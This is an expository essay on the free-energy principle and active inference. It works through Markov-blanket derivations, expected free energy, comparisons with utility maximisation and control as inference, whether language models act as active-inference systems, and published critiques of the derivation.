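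The lack of a direct influence between inside and outside doesn't guarantee this. An earlier reading may have left traces in both the relay and the room, and these would still be related after the reading changed. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020), a reply to a critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, therefore restricts the principle to systems that have both the missing influences and the Markov blanket. It also rules out circulating flows that couple the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. With these restrictions, the flow of the internal and active states depends only on the thing's own states and, apart from any circulation, descends the gradient of their surprisal.

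We can now introduce beliefs into the derivation. Each blanket state has a corresponding most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. We can pair the two and call the distribution the belief that the internal state encodes. For example, suppose that when the blanket variable is b, the most likely internal value is 2b and the external variable averages b/2. An internal value of 4 then corresponds to a blanket value of 2, so the belief it encodes is a distribution over external states with an average of 1.

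The pairing works only if no two blanket states share the same most likely internal state. If the internal variable were most likely to be 0 for every blanket state, it couldn't encode different beliefs about different surroundings. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* adds that internal variables and active variables should each outnumber sensory ones, and concludes that the principle applies to large things with complicated interiors. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, use "belief" as a technical term for a probability distribution, without implying that the system holds anything to be true.

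The last step brings in free energy. Because we defined the belief q as the exact distribution of external states given the blanket, its divergence from the Bayesian answer is zero. F therefore equals the surprisal of the thing's own states, and we can write one in place of the other:

average flow of internal and active states = −Γ∇F + Q∇F

Here ∇F is the slope of F in each direction, Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q describes the circulation. This central result is called the free-energy lemma. The internal states look as if they are inferring what is outside, and the active states look as if they are making the observations fit.

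### How much inference the result contains

Ordinary variational inference lowers F by reducing the divergence. In the thermometer example, the observation stayed fixed, and removing the divergence accounted for the whole fall in F from 1.08 to 0.27. In the derivation, however, the divergence is zero from the start, so it contributes nothing to the slope. Friston and colleagues raise this difference and ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that, if the noise is smooth, the most likely paths of the internal states are also the paths of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. They present this as a formal connection that goes beyond an as-if description.

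Another option is to choose a definite shape for the belief, such as a bell curve, in which case the divergence is usually above zero. This gap between F and surprisal doesn't matter if it is the same size everywhere, because adding a constant to F leaves its slope unchanged. If the gap varies, moving downhill on F can differ from moving downhill on surprisal. Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that the gap is not guaranteed to be constant. They make the more careful claim that the system can be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and say that the principle does not include the claim that self-organisation to a steady state minimises variational free energy.

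The inference interpretation also holds only on average. The internal states that encode beliefs are averages for a given blanket state, and at any moment noise may push the actual internal state some way from that average. Friston and colleagues compare this to neuroscientists averaging many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus.

The derivation is symmetric between the bacterium and its surroundings. If we swap the labels "internal" and "external", and "sensory" and "active", we can use the same steps to describe the surroundings as inferring the state of the bacterium. The claim that only the bacterium has beliefs therefore needs a further reason.

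### Paths instead of steady states

A newer version drops the steady-state assumption. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assigns probabilities to whole paths through time instead of to single states. The most likely path is the one the system would take without noise, and any departure from it adds to the path's surprisal.

For the room at 22 degrees, the most likely path starts by cooling at 1 degree per hour. In the simplest version of the formula, extra surprisal builds up at a rate of (actual speed − flow)²/(4Γ). The noise strength Γ is 0.5, so staying at 22 degrees adds 0.5 nats per hour, while cooling at the expected speed adds nothing. We can calculate this without knowing how the room behaves in the long run.

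The boundary is also easier to establish for paths. If the internal and external states don't influence each other directly, and the noise in each group of variables is independent of the noise in the others, then the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's whole history. The traces are no longer a problem because they came through the blanket, so its history includes them. The remaining steps are much the same. Friston and colleagues still have to assume that different blanket paths correspond to different internal paths, so that an internal path can encode a belief about an external one. They also assume that the rules of change stay fixed over the period, and for complicated flows their approximation is accurate only over short times.

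In this version, Friston and colleagues conclude more modestly that we can say only that the internal states look as if they are inferring something, because an observer sees only the blanket. Even that is impossible to check if a thing has no active states, and their example is the interior of a black hole.

Ramstead and colleagues call the wider field around these results "Bayesian mechanics". It consists of theories of physical systems that look as if they hold probabilistic beliefs about their surroundings, and the free-energy principle is at its core. They present the principle as a method of modelling that starts from a definition of a "thing", and they deny that it describes what things really are. Possati's *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the principle to product design, treating the surface of a cup as its Markov blanket, and likewise calls the principle "an as-if formulation"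 that recasts physical dynamics as inference.

### Active inference and expected free energy

Nothing in the derivation so far looks ahead. The active states respond to the present slope of F, and the system's beliefs are about what is outside it now. Some authors already call this "active inference", but the theory of agents that usually goes by that name is about planning. An active inference agent has beliefs about the future, including what it would observe under each of several plans, called policies. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and favours the policies with the lowest scores:

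G = expected cost − expected information gain

The penalty for an observation is its surprisal under a prior preference, a probability distribution over future observations that gives high probability to those the agent prefers. Information gain is the divergence between the agent's belief about the hidden state after an observation and its belief before, averaged over the observations it might make.

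Suppose an agent thinks a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and can look at one of two thermometers. One is always accurate. The other is stuck on "high", and the agent knows it. If the prior preference gives "high" a probability of 0.7, the working thermometer has an expected surprisal of 0.78 nats under that preference and an information gain of 0.69, so its G is 0.09. The stuck one has an expected surprisal of 0.36 and no information gain, so its G is 0.36, and the agent looks at the working thermometer. If the preference for "high" is 0.9 instead, G is 0.51 for the working thermometer and 0.11 for the stuck one, so the agent chooses the reading it prefers over the informative one. The formula determines how information gain is weighed against preference, but someone has to specify how strong the preference is.

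G also splits into risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how unreliably observations would reflect the hidden state. Neither thermometer has any ambiguity, because each gives a completely predictable reading once we know whether the room is warm. Their scores therefore differ only in risk.

Minimising F is not the same as minimising G, despite the similar names. F evaluates a belief against an observation the system already has, whereas G evaluates a plan using observations the system doesn't have yet. G is also lower for plans that are expected to change the agent's beliefs. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, F is an upper bound on surprisal but G isn't a bound. Millidge and colleagues define expected free energy slightly differently, so that it does bound expected surprisal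 while a system is settling towards its steady state, but they still have to introduce G as a new quantity.

Friston and colleagues derive the expected free energy, G, from the mathematics of paths, but only for things whose own states are subject to vanishingly small noise, so that their internal and active paths follow exactly from their sensory paths. For such things, the surprisal of a path of internal and active states equals its G, so the most likely path is the one with the lowest G. Friston and colleagues suggest that large things such as people come close to this condition because random fluctuations average out.

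This is still a result about which path is most likely. A thing could follow the path with the lowest G without representing any alternatives, just as a ball follows the path of least action without comparing trajectories. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* describes something closer to planning in "strange" particles, whose active states don't directly influence their internal states. Such a particle has to infer its own actions from their sensory effects, so it has beliefs about its actions as well as its surroundings. Most things that meet the principle's conditions don't have this structure.

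In practice, modellers who use the theory compare policies explicitly. They usually divide time into steps, list the available policies, write down a generative model and a prior preference, and have a program compute G for each policy. The derivation provides none of these choices. In the case without noise, the typical paths of the thing determine the preference, whereas a modeller can choose any preference, including one that encodes the rewards of a game. Modellers also keep the ambiguity term so that their agents will avoid uncertain situations, although for a thing without noise, ambiguity is always at its minimum and makes no difference.

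Active inference models also don't depend on the free-energy principle. A programmer can build an agent that minimises expected free energy without showing that it has a Markov blanket or a steady state. *The free energy principle and the internal model principle* (Baltieri, 2023) describes expected free energy as an alternative cost function that would ideally come from the free-energy principle but "can stand without it". So a model that predicts behaviour well is not in itself evidence for the principle, and a flaw in the principle's derivation wouldn't make the model useless.

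### The thermostat in both descriptions

The free-energy principle can be applied to a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms. The air in the room is the external state, the strip's temperature is the sensory state, its bend is the internal state, and the heater's output is the active state. If the strip's temperature has a long-run average of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, then a drop from 20 to 17 degrees raises its surprisal by 3²/2, or 4.5 nats. The heater comes on, the strip warms up and the surprisal falls again. Each amount of bend corresponds to a distribution over room temperatures, which we can call the thermostat's belief. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* compares how active states reduce prediction errors to the behaviour of a thermostat.

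The thermostat fits the derivation only approximately, though this doesn't affect how well it works. The derivation assumes a smooth flow, which a heater that switches on abruptly doesn't have, so a heater with variable output fits better. An on/off switch alone couldn't serve as the internal state, because it is in the same position at 17 degrees as at 19 and so can't encode a different belief for each. A device with one sensory, one internal and one active variable also has fewer variables than Friston and colleagues require.

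To describe the thermostat in terms of active inference, we have to add a prior preference and a model of what the heater does. Suppose the room is cold and the preference assigns a probability of 0.8 to a high reading. The model predicts a high reading with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. We assume the thermometer is perfectly reliable.

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected information gain | G |
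|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| Heater off | 1.471 | 0.325 | 1.146 |

The information gain is the same either way, so the choice depends only on the preference, and the heater comes on. A real thermostat also turns the heater on, but without a model, a list of policies or any calculation of G. Some supporters of active inference still count the thermostat as an agent because its behaviour fits the description.

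An engineer could build a controller that carried out the calculation, and it would behave differently from the metal strip in some conditions. Given a forecast of a cold night, it might start heating while the room was still at 20 degrees. If it had a second thermometer and evidence that the first might be faulty, it might check the second before acting. The strip does neither, because it bends only in response to its present temperature.

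## Whether minimising surprise is optimisation without a goal

The metal-strip thermostat keeps surprisal low without calculating anything, which suggests that a system can optimise without having a goal. The argument goes like this:

1. A system that persists minimises its surprisal.
2. To minimise a quantity is to optimise it.
3. A system can minimise surprisal without representing any outcome as the preferred one.
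4. So a system can optimise without a goal.

The conclusion follows only if "minimise" means the same thing throughout, but the word can mean following a certain path, settling into a certain state or choosing among options.

### What persistence implies

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, call the principle's description of persisting systems "somewhat tautological". The system's own long-run behaviour determines what counts as surprising. A room with a working heater is nearly always close to 20 degrees, so 5 degrees has a high surprisal there. If the heater breaks for good and the room settles around 5 degrees, 20 becomes the surprising temperature, and the room minimises surprisal as well as before. We therefore can't tell from this description which states a system will keep to. Friston and colleagues add that nobody has established comparable descriptions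 for some open systems, including certain chemical mixtures that react as they spread.

"Minimises" is also a bit strong. The room in the derivation drifts back towards 20 degrees, with a long-run standard deviation of 1 degree. Its surprisal changes on average by 0.5 − 0.5x² nats per hour, where x is the distance from 20 in degrees. At 22 degrees, surprisal falls by 1.5 nats per hour. At exactly 20 degrees, it rises by 0.5, because noise can only push the room away. Over the long run, average surprisal doesn't fall. The premise therefore means only that the system tends to come back when it has strayed unusually far.

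When noise is negligible, circulating motion dominates, and a system can go round a loop while its free energy stays constant. Friston and colleagues point out that such a system will look as if it is seeking each state in the loop in turn, although no quantity is going down.

### Minimal quantities in physics

If minimising a quantity is always optimising it, much of physics is optimisation. Suppose a microscopic bead sits in a bowl of water, where molecules constantly knock it about. The probability of finding the bead at a given height falls exponentially with its energy there, so its surprisal is its energy divided by a constant, plus another constant. Minimising surprisal is therefore the same process as rolling downhill. As with the larger ball, Flint would count the bead as a weak optimising system, and Hubinger and colleagues would not.

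A thrown ball has even less in common with an optimiser. Its path has the lowest action, which is kinetic minus potential energy, added up over the flight. Suppose someone throws a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. The ball peaks at about 5 metres, and the action is about −33.3 joule-seconds. Similar paths peaking at 4 or 6 metres in the same 2 seconds would have an action of −32. But nothing tests those other paths during the flight. The ball's acceleration at each moment depends only on the forces at that moment.

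The ball isn't heading for the catcher's hand either. If a gust knocks it sideways, it doesn't correct its course, and its new path has the lowest action of any path to wherever it ends up. So a quantity can be minimal even though the system has no target and selects nothing. The steady-state version of the free-energy principle applies to things as simple as the bead, and the path-based version also covers things like the ball. We can call both cases optimisation, but that gives us no reason to expect either system to plan, or even to resist interference.

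### How the goal returns as a distribution

The bead doesn't represent a preferred outcome, so the third premise is true of it. Systems that plan are different, because they still have goals, represented as probability distributions.

Take an agent whose utility is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. We can turn the utilities U into probabilities with the formula

p(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Z

where β is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 2, the probability of "warm" is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The surprisals are 0.13 nats for warm and 2.13 for cold, so they differ by exactly twice the difference in utility. If turning the heater on makes the room warm with probability 0.9 and leaving it off makes it warm with probability 0.1, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected surprisals are 0.33 and 1.93. Minimising expected surprisal under this distribution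 always leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility. The value of β makes no difference. With β = 1 the probability of "warm" is 0.73 and with β = 5 it is 0.99, but the ranking of actions stays the same.

John Wentworth gives a version of this in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable states and long ones for improbable states, so in a code built for the distribution above, "warm" costs 0.18 bits on average and "cold" costs 3.07. To optimise, on this account, is to make the world cheaper to describe in a code fixed in advance. For a house under construction, the code has short descriptions for states with a finished house and long ones for states with piles of lumber. Wentworth shows that the translation works in both directions: every such code corresponds to a utility function and every utility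 function to a family of codes, one for each β. (This assumes a finite number of outcomes, or at least that Z is finite.)

Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a goal. If we chose a code that gave short descriptions to piles of lumber, the same procedure would take the house apart. A reader's review of the post contrasts Wentworth's optimiser, which changes the world to fit the model, with machine learning, where training changes the model to fit the data.

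Applied work on active inference usually states the goal openly. Each of the following three systems has a goal, though none uses a reward function. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that its approach needs no explicit reward function, but its model includes a distribution over preferred future observations, which the paper labels "goals". In *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), an active-inference controller becomes a PI controller in a limiting case. A PI controller is a standard industrial device that responds to the present error and its accumulated total, and it needs a set point to calculate that error. The arcade-game agent in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* works backwards from its goal states to find the shortest route, and rules out moves into costly states.

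### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning also has a method that treats choosing an action as inference, called control as inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference. Control as inference adds an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", and gives it a probability of exp(r), where r is the reward. The agent assumes that the event happened and infers which action it probably took.

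Suppose the reward is 0 for a warm room and −2 for a cold one. The event then has a probability of 1 in a warm room and 0.14 in a cold one. The event's overall probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.91, with the heater on and 0.22 with it off. If the agent initially considered both actions equally likely, Bayes' rule makes "on" 80% likely given the event.

An agent that assumes it will succeed can also end up assuming it will be lucky. Suppose one action brings a certain reward of −1, and another brings 0 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble has a worse average reward, −2, but it gives the imaginary event a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the safe action. An agent that conditions on success will therefore tend to favour the gamble. The usual remedy, as Millidge and colleagues explain, is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about what follows from each action. It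 can then improve its prospects only by acting differently, and its choice depends on the average reward.

The two approaches put the goal in different places. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds the goal as a separate variable. Active inference builds the goal into the model, which then predicts that the agent will observe what it prefers. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes this as encoding goals through priors instead of through conditioning. In that sense an active-inference agent has no separately represented goal. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the agent's predictions as forecasts, since a prediction of warmth may only mean that the agent is going to turn on the heater. (Whether an agent can want something without expecting it is a further dispute.)

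### Where expected free energy departs from utility

The translation has preserved every choice so far, but expected free energy can change some choices because it subtracts information gain. Suppose the agent can choose between a heater that always warms the room and one that works 90% of the time, and then reads a perfectly reliable thermometer. The preference for warm is still 0.88.

| Heater | Expected utility | Expected surprisal | Information gain | G |
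|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 1 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Works 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.002 |

A utility maximiser picks the heater that always works, but the active-inference agent picks the unreliable one. Wentworth's version explains this by splitting the average description length into the entropy of the outcomes plus the divergence of the actual distribution from the preferred one. Here the information gain equals the entropy, so subtracting it from the description length leaves only the divergence, and the unreliable heater's 90% chance of warmth is closer to the preferred 88% than certainty is.

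The multiplier β, which had no effect before, can now also reverse the agent's choice even when the utilities stay the same. With β = 4, G is 0.018 for the reliable heater and 0.093 for the other, so the agent switches to the reliable one. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) treats this handling of the desired distribution as the main difference between active inference and its rivals, and asks whether preferences should be stated as a distribution at all.

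The defence of rewarding information gain is that it makes agents explore sensibly. Millidge and colleagues point out that control as inference provides only random exploration, whereas an active-inference agent looks for observations it can learn from, which is a real advantage in an unfamiliar environment. But a utility maximiser that plans ahead also gathers information when a later decision depends on it. Expected free energy rewards information even when no decision depends on it, as with the unreliable heater, where the agent learns only whether the heater happened to work this time.

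### Goal-models instead of utility functions

Wentworth uses the likeness between goals and probability models to give utility functions a firmer basis, while Richard Ngo uses it to replace them. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), he proposes that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. We can then talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which makes no sense if the goal is a bare utility function.

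Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. An architect's goal-model of a cathedral includes details of how its parts fit together, but she may be unable to say whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another. She keeps moving towards the cathedral she has in mind. Ngo compares this process to Demski's control, and thinks it works best near the goal. For example, a chief executive can steer a company, but a student who wants to become a chief executive first has to select a plan. Ngo suggests that even this selection may serve a control process, in which people adjust their lives to fit their ideas of who they are.

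A goal-model that assigns a probability to every outcome also gives every outcome a score, namely its log probability, so by Wentworth's translation it is just as global as a utility function. Ngo's goal-models therefore differ from utility functions only if they are incomplete, or if their internal structure affects what agents do. He seems to have something like this in mind, since he suggests that a world model may consist of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and he is interested in how they settle on one prediction. One commenter similarly argues that two goals could rank all outcomes identically and still differ in how an agent would repair them after discovering that something it valued doesn't exist. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and doesn't yet have a definition of a world model to build it on. Even if the idea succeeds, it gives a different account of what a goal is, so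 it doesn't support optimisation without one.

### A learned world model in training and in use

Training minimises average surprisal by fitting the model to the data, not by changing the world. Training a model on old weather records makes it better at predicting storms but doesn't affect how likely storms are.

Once the weights are fixed, the network may not minimise surprisal. When an improbable word arrives, the network calculates the next set of probabilities without reducing that word's surprisal. When the model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, the average surprisal at each step equals their entropy. Always printing the most probable word lowers the surprisal, but that rule is part of the surrounding program.

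Some networks do minimise free energy afresh for each input. In a predictive-coding network, prediction errors repeatedly adjust the network's beliefs until they settle. The weather computer's estimate works in much the same way. Its earlier forecast was 10 degrees, and the thermometer read 13. If the estimate starts at 10 and moves by 0.3 times the slope of the cost at each step, it goes to 10.9, 11.4 and 11.7 on the way to 12. This is direct optimisation in Millidge's sense, but it changes only beliefs, and the thermometer reading stays at 13.

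*An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* notes that prediction errors can also drive action. If an engineer connects the computer's error signal to an air conditioner, the device can change the temperature as well as its estimate. The total prediction error reaches zero only when both the estimate and the reading are 10, so the device cools the air to 10 degrees. Connecting the air conditioner has turned the 10 from a forecast into a set point without changing its value.

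A device that minimises surprise is probably the best example of goal-free optimisation in a predictive system, because it has no separate representation of a preferred outcome. It still steers towards an outcome, which can be found by looking at its forecast. A safety engineer who searched only for something labelled as a goal would miss it.

Designers can also keep the two roles apart. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software that connects its estimates of different quantities through known regularities. For a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer, these regularities improve its estimates of where things are. They also determine which movement would bring the robot closer to its goal, but only after somebody has specified the goal. The software follows the steepest available path at each moment and doesn't search through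 future trajectories, so it pursues an explicit goal without planning in the usual sense.

### Language models as active-inference systems

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models are unusual active-inference systems with a gap in the loop from action to perception. During training, a language model does something like perception when it builds a generative model of its inputs by reducing prediction error. Its outputs are like actions because they affect web pages, users' plans, other software and how people think. But the model mostly can't perceive these effects. When the paper was written, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, and little information about a deployed model's effects made it back into training.

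Kulveit and colleagues expected three feedback loops, from loosest to tightest, to close the gap: models' published text would enter later training sets, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and models would learn continuously from users' responses. They predicted that tighter loops would make models more self-aware and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

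Training models on earlier models' output doesn't necessarily give them a drive to make text predictable. Suppose people write "colour" 40% of the time and "color" the rest, and half of each new training set comes from the previous model. If the first model writes "colour" 60% of the time, the share falls to 50% in the next training set, then to 45%, and continues towards 40%, because each model only matches the text it was trained on. Now suppose a program always prints whichever spelling the model considers more probable. The share of "colour" in the training set rises to 70% and stays there. The text has become more predictable (0.88 bits per choice of spelling instead of 0.97), but only because of the printing rule. For models to acquire a drive to make text predictable, training would have to favour them for the effects of their outputs, as Krueger and colleagues' population-based training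 did.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), see a deeper difference between living things and generative AI. Living things learn models that have to control the sensory consequences of their own actions, and acting constantly tests those models. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential for genuine understanding, and that generative AI lacks it because it learns passively. Replying to an earlier version of the paper, Kulveit and colleagues had argued that the difference was mostly a matter of degree and might soon disappear.

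Two years later, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, still describe AI systems as largely lacking autonomy and goals. An animal has needs from the start because it must regulate its own body, while developers add objectives to an AI system later. But they now say it is unclear whether passive training will run into a fundamental limit, and that such training could produce similar representations in some areas, such as space.

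Their description fits pure next-word predictors better than the systems developers build from them. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) says that language models don't use actions in the formal sense, but notes that some methods add action tokens to a model's reasoning. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) suggests that simple next-word predictors might have no goals of their own, while an agent that helps a user write working code may need them. In that case the goal comes from the task and the further training rather than from minimising surprisal.

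*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is the surprisal a model expects on average. For a chat-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Chat replies may just be easier to predict, so they also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The untuned version of Llama did not show this effect. In the tuned models, the difference between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the others' was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

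The tuned Llama model also seemed to settle on a topic before it began to write. When the researchers asked it 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it named the same food much more often than the untuned version did. When they started its answer with a different food, its entropy went up. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret all this as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one, with outputs that the model treats as its own.

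The tuned models are probably not working to keep their own surprisal low. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the effect had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and it spread to other text formats after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither method trained the model on text it had just written, so neither rewarded it for making its own future inputs predictable. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a simpler mechanism. Further training makes a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, which fills its context with unsurprising tokens, and these lower the entropy of the next prediction, as they do to some extent even in untuned models. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that pushing the activations towards the pattern for a surprising token raised the output entropy, so the model does use a representation of surprisal to set its confidence, but that is different from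 choosing words in order to reduce surprisal.

### Models that reach into the future

Supporters of the free-energy principle have narrowed the claim. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) build on the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between purposeful organisms and processes that merely have an end point. A cup of tea cools to room temperature at a rate that depends only on the current difference between its temperature and the room's, so we can describe the process without attributing expectations to the cup. They say the same of evolution because selection acts on the variants that exist now, even though its results can suggest foresight.

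Someone who adds cold milk to her tea, by contrast, expects the tea to be too hot, predicts what the milk will do, and may take a small sip first to check. Her model covers the future consequences of alternative actions, which Beni and Friston call temporal depth. On their account, only systems with temporal depth have goals in the full sense: "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". So they accept that minimising surprisal from moment to moment gives a process a direction, but not that it gives the process a goal.

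They also identify agents with the "strange" particles of the path-based theory, which have to infer their own actions from the sensory effects. Such an agent believes that it will act to minimise expected free energy, and its movements make the belief true. This test differs from temporal depth. A chess program that stores each move it plays in memory never has to infer it, so the program isn't strange, but it does evaluate the consequences of alternative moves.

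Predicting the future isn't enough to give a system a goal either. The weather computer predicts days ahead, but its model includes none of the computer's own actions. Bengio and colleagues' proposed Predictor could estimate the effects of its own forecasts, but it would still need a separate rule to choose between two forecasts that would each come true if made. In expected free energy, the prior preference provides that rule, so the version of the theory that applies to real agents includes a preference, which the argument for goal-free optimisation leaves out.

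It may also be hard to tell whether a system has temporal depth. Beni and Friston often write only that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of their choices. If looking that way were enough, evolution might qualify after all. To exclude evolution, they need a fact about the mechanism, such as whether something in the system represents a later state and affects what the system does now. Researchers can test this in a trained network by changing its activations, as Jenner and colleagues did with the third move in chess puzzles. By that standard, the look-ahead in larger language models gives them some temporal depth, though nobody has shown that these models compare alternatives.

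## Disputes over the derivation and over what the models describe

Several researchers have found gaps in the free-energy derivation, on which the claim that persisting things look as if they make inferences rests. Other critics accept the mathematics but dispute what it describes. A scientist's model can represent a bacterium as inferring its surroundings even if nothing in the bacterium resembles inference, just as a red dot on a map can represent a town without resembling it.

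### Gaps in the derivation

In 2013, Friston defined a thing's boundary by missing influences: the inside and the outside don't directly affect each other. His later papers define it by statistical independence between the inside and the outside once the boundary's state is known, which is the usual meaning of a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has only four variables: the outside, a sensor, an actuator and the inside. Each tends to return to zero, and they influence one another, except that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other. Once the states of the sensor and the actuator are known, a correlation of about 0.15 remains between the inside and the outside, whereas with a Markov blanket it would be zero.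 *A free energy principle for a particular physics* had treated the missing influences as enough to guarantee a blanket.

Biehl and colleagues also found problems with the free-energy lemma. In the 2013 version, each internal state encodes a belief about the outside, and the lemma requires a belief that makes the system's average motion follow the slope of free energy. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems with a proper blanket for which no such belief exists. In one of their examples, the divergence between the belief and the exact Bayesian answer can be arbitrarily large while its slope stays at zero. This undermines Friston's argument that the divergence has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum and therefore zero.

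Friston and colleagues concede that the early papers left assumptions unstated, and they treat the counterexamples as systems that their restricted version doesn't cover. They also reply that the divergence is harmless as long as it is constant.

That is right about how the system moves, but it allows the belief we attribute to the system to be badly wrong. Suppose the exact Bayesian answer is always a bell curve centred on the thermometer's reading, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. We could instead attribute to the thermostat a bell curve of the same width centred 15 degrees higher. The divergence between the two is 15²/2, or 112.5 nats, at every reading, so the slope of free energy is the same as for the correct belief. A thermostat credited with believing that a 20-degree room is at 35 degrees would therefore behave exactly like one credited with the correct belief. We can avoid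 this by defining the belief as the exact Bayesian answer, but Biehl and colleagues point out that the lemma is then trivially true.

Newer versions pair each belief with the most likely internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical objections to the lemma don't apply to these versions, but they doubt that the internal states still encode the beliefs. In the earlier thermometer example, the heater's relay carries no information about the room beyond what the thermometer provides. When the thermometer reads "high", the relay's most likely state is also "high", so we assign that state the belief that the room is 95% likely to be warm. But someone who saw only that the relay was "high" should be just 93% confident that the room is warm, and the relay registers "low" one time in ten when the thermometer reads "high".

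Another problem remains even when the blanket is perfect. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) noticed that the derivation gives the average rate at which states change for a given blanket state. Some of Friston's papers treat this as the rate at which the most likely state changes, but the two can be quite different.

Suppose we measure an outside variable and a sensor reading as differences from their averages. Each returns towards zero at an hourly rate equal to its size, and each also adds 0.1 times its own value to the other's hourly rate of change. The most likely outside value is always a tenth of the reading, so it is 0.2 when the reading is 2. At those values, the outside variable's average rate of change is −0.2 + 0.1 × 2, or zero. But the reading is falling by about 2 an hour, so the most likely outside value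 is falling by about 0.2 an hour. The slope of free energy is zero because the belief is already at the minimum, but that minimum moves as the reading falls.

Aguilera and colleagues found in simulations that the two quantities diverged even with very little noise. They compare the claim that a system performs inference on average to the claim that a population's actions maximise its reproductive fitness on average. The claim about fitness could be true and still be of very little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next.

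### Few systems or nearly all of them

Aguilera and colleagues also asked how many systems meet the derivation's conditions. They studied very simple ones, in which all influences are weak and each is proportional to the variable that exerts it. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, the correlation left between inside and outside is roughly

(sensor's effect on outside × sensor's effect on inside + actuator's effect on outside × actuator's effect on inside) / 4

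If all four effects are 0.1, this is 0.005, so the blanket nearly holds. At this level of approximation, it holds exactly only if the two products cancel or are both zero. Both are zero in a one-way loop from the outside to the sensor, to the inside, to the actuator and back to the outside.

The restriction on circulating flows is harder to meet. Its strictest form rules out any circulation between the four groups of variables, which in these systems requires every influence between groups to have an equal influence in the other direction. The thermometer would have to warm the air as strongly as the air warms the thermometer. Aguilera and colleagues consider this symmetry highly unusual for living things. Biehl and colleagues had also found that without circulation between the inside or outside and the blanket, the sensor can't directly affect the inside and the actuator can't directly affect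 the outside. A thermostat like that could warm the room only by warming its own metal strip. Friston and colleagues avoid this by allowing circulation between the outside and the sensor, and between the inside and the actuator. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how this looser version leads to free-energy minimisation.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing influences don't guarantee a blanket, but they leave open whether suitable systems are rare, which depends on the systems we expect to find. If most interactions are local, each variable has links to only a few others. The terms that could prevent a blanket multiply two lists of links entry by entry, so they vanish when the lists have no entry in common. Two random lists of three links have no overlap 29% of the time when there are 10 variables to choose from, and 99% of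 the time when there are 1,000. But if each list has 300 links out of 1,000, some overlap is practically certain. Heins and Da Costa say that researchers still need to check whether interactions are local in realistic models.

Raja, Valluri and colleagues raised a more direct objection in 2021. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, summarises it: the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and some interesting systems don't have them, so it doesn't apply to those systems. A candle flame is a difficult case because gas constantly flows through it and its edge keeps moving.

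Ramstead replies that most of these systems do have blankets. He cites a 2022 proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of a sparsely coupled system approaches 1 as the system gains variables. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which allow some dependence between inside and outside. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it tends towards zero as systems grow.

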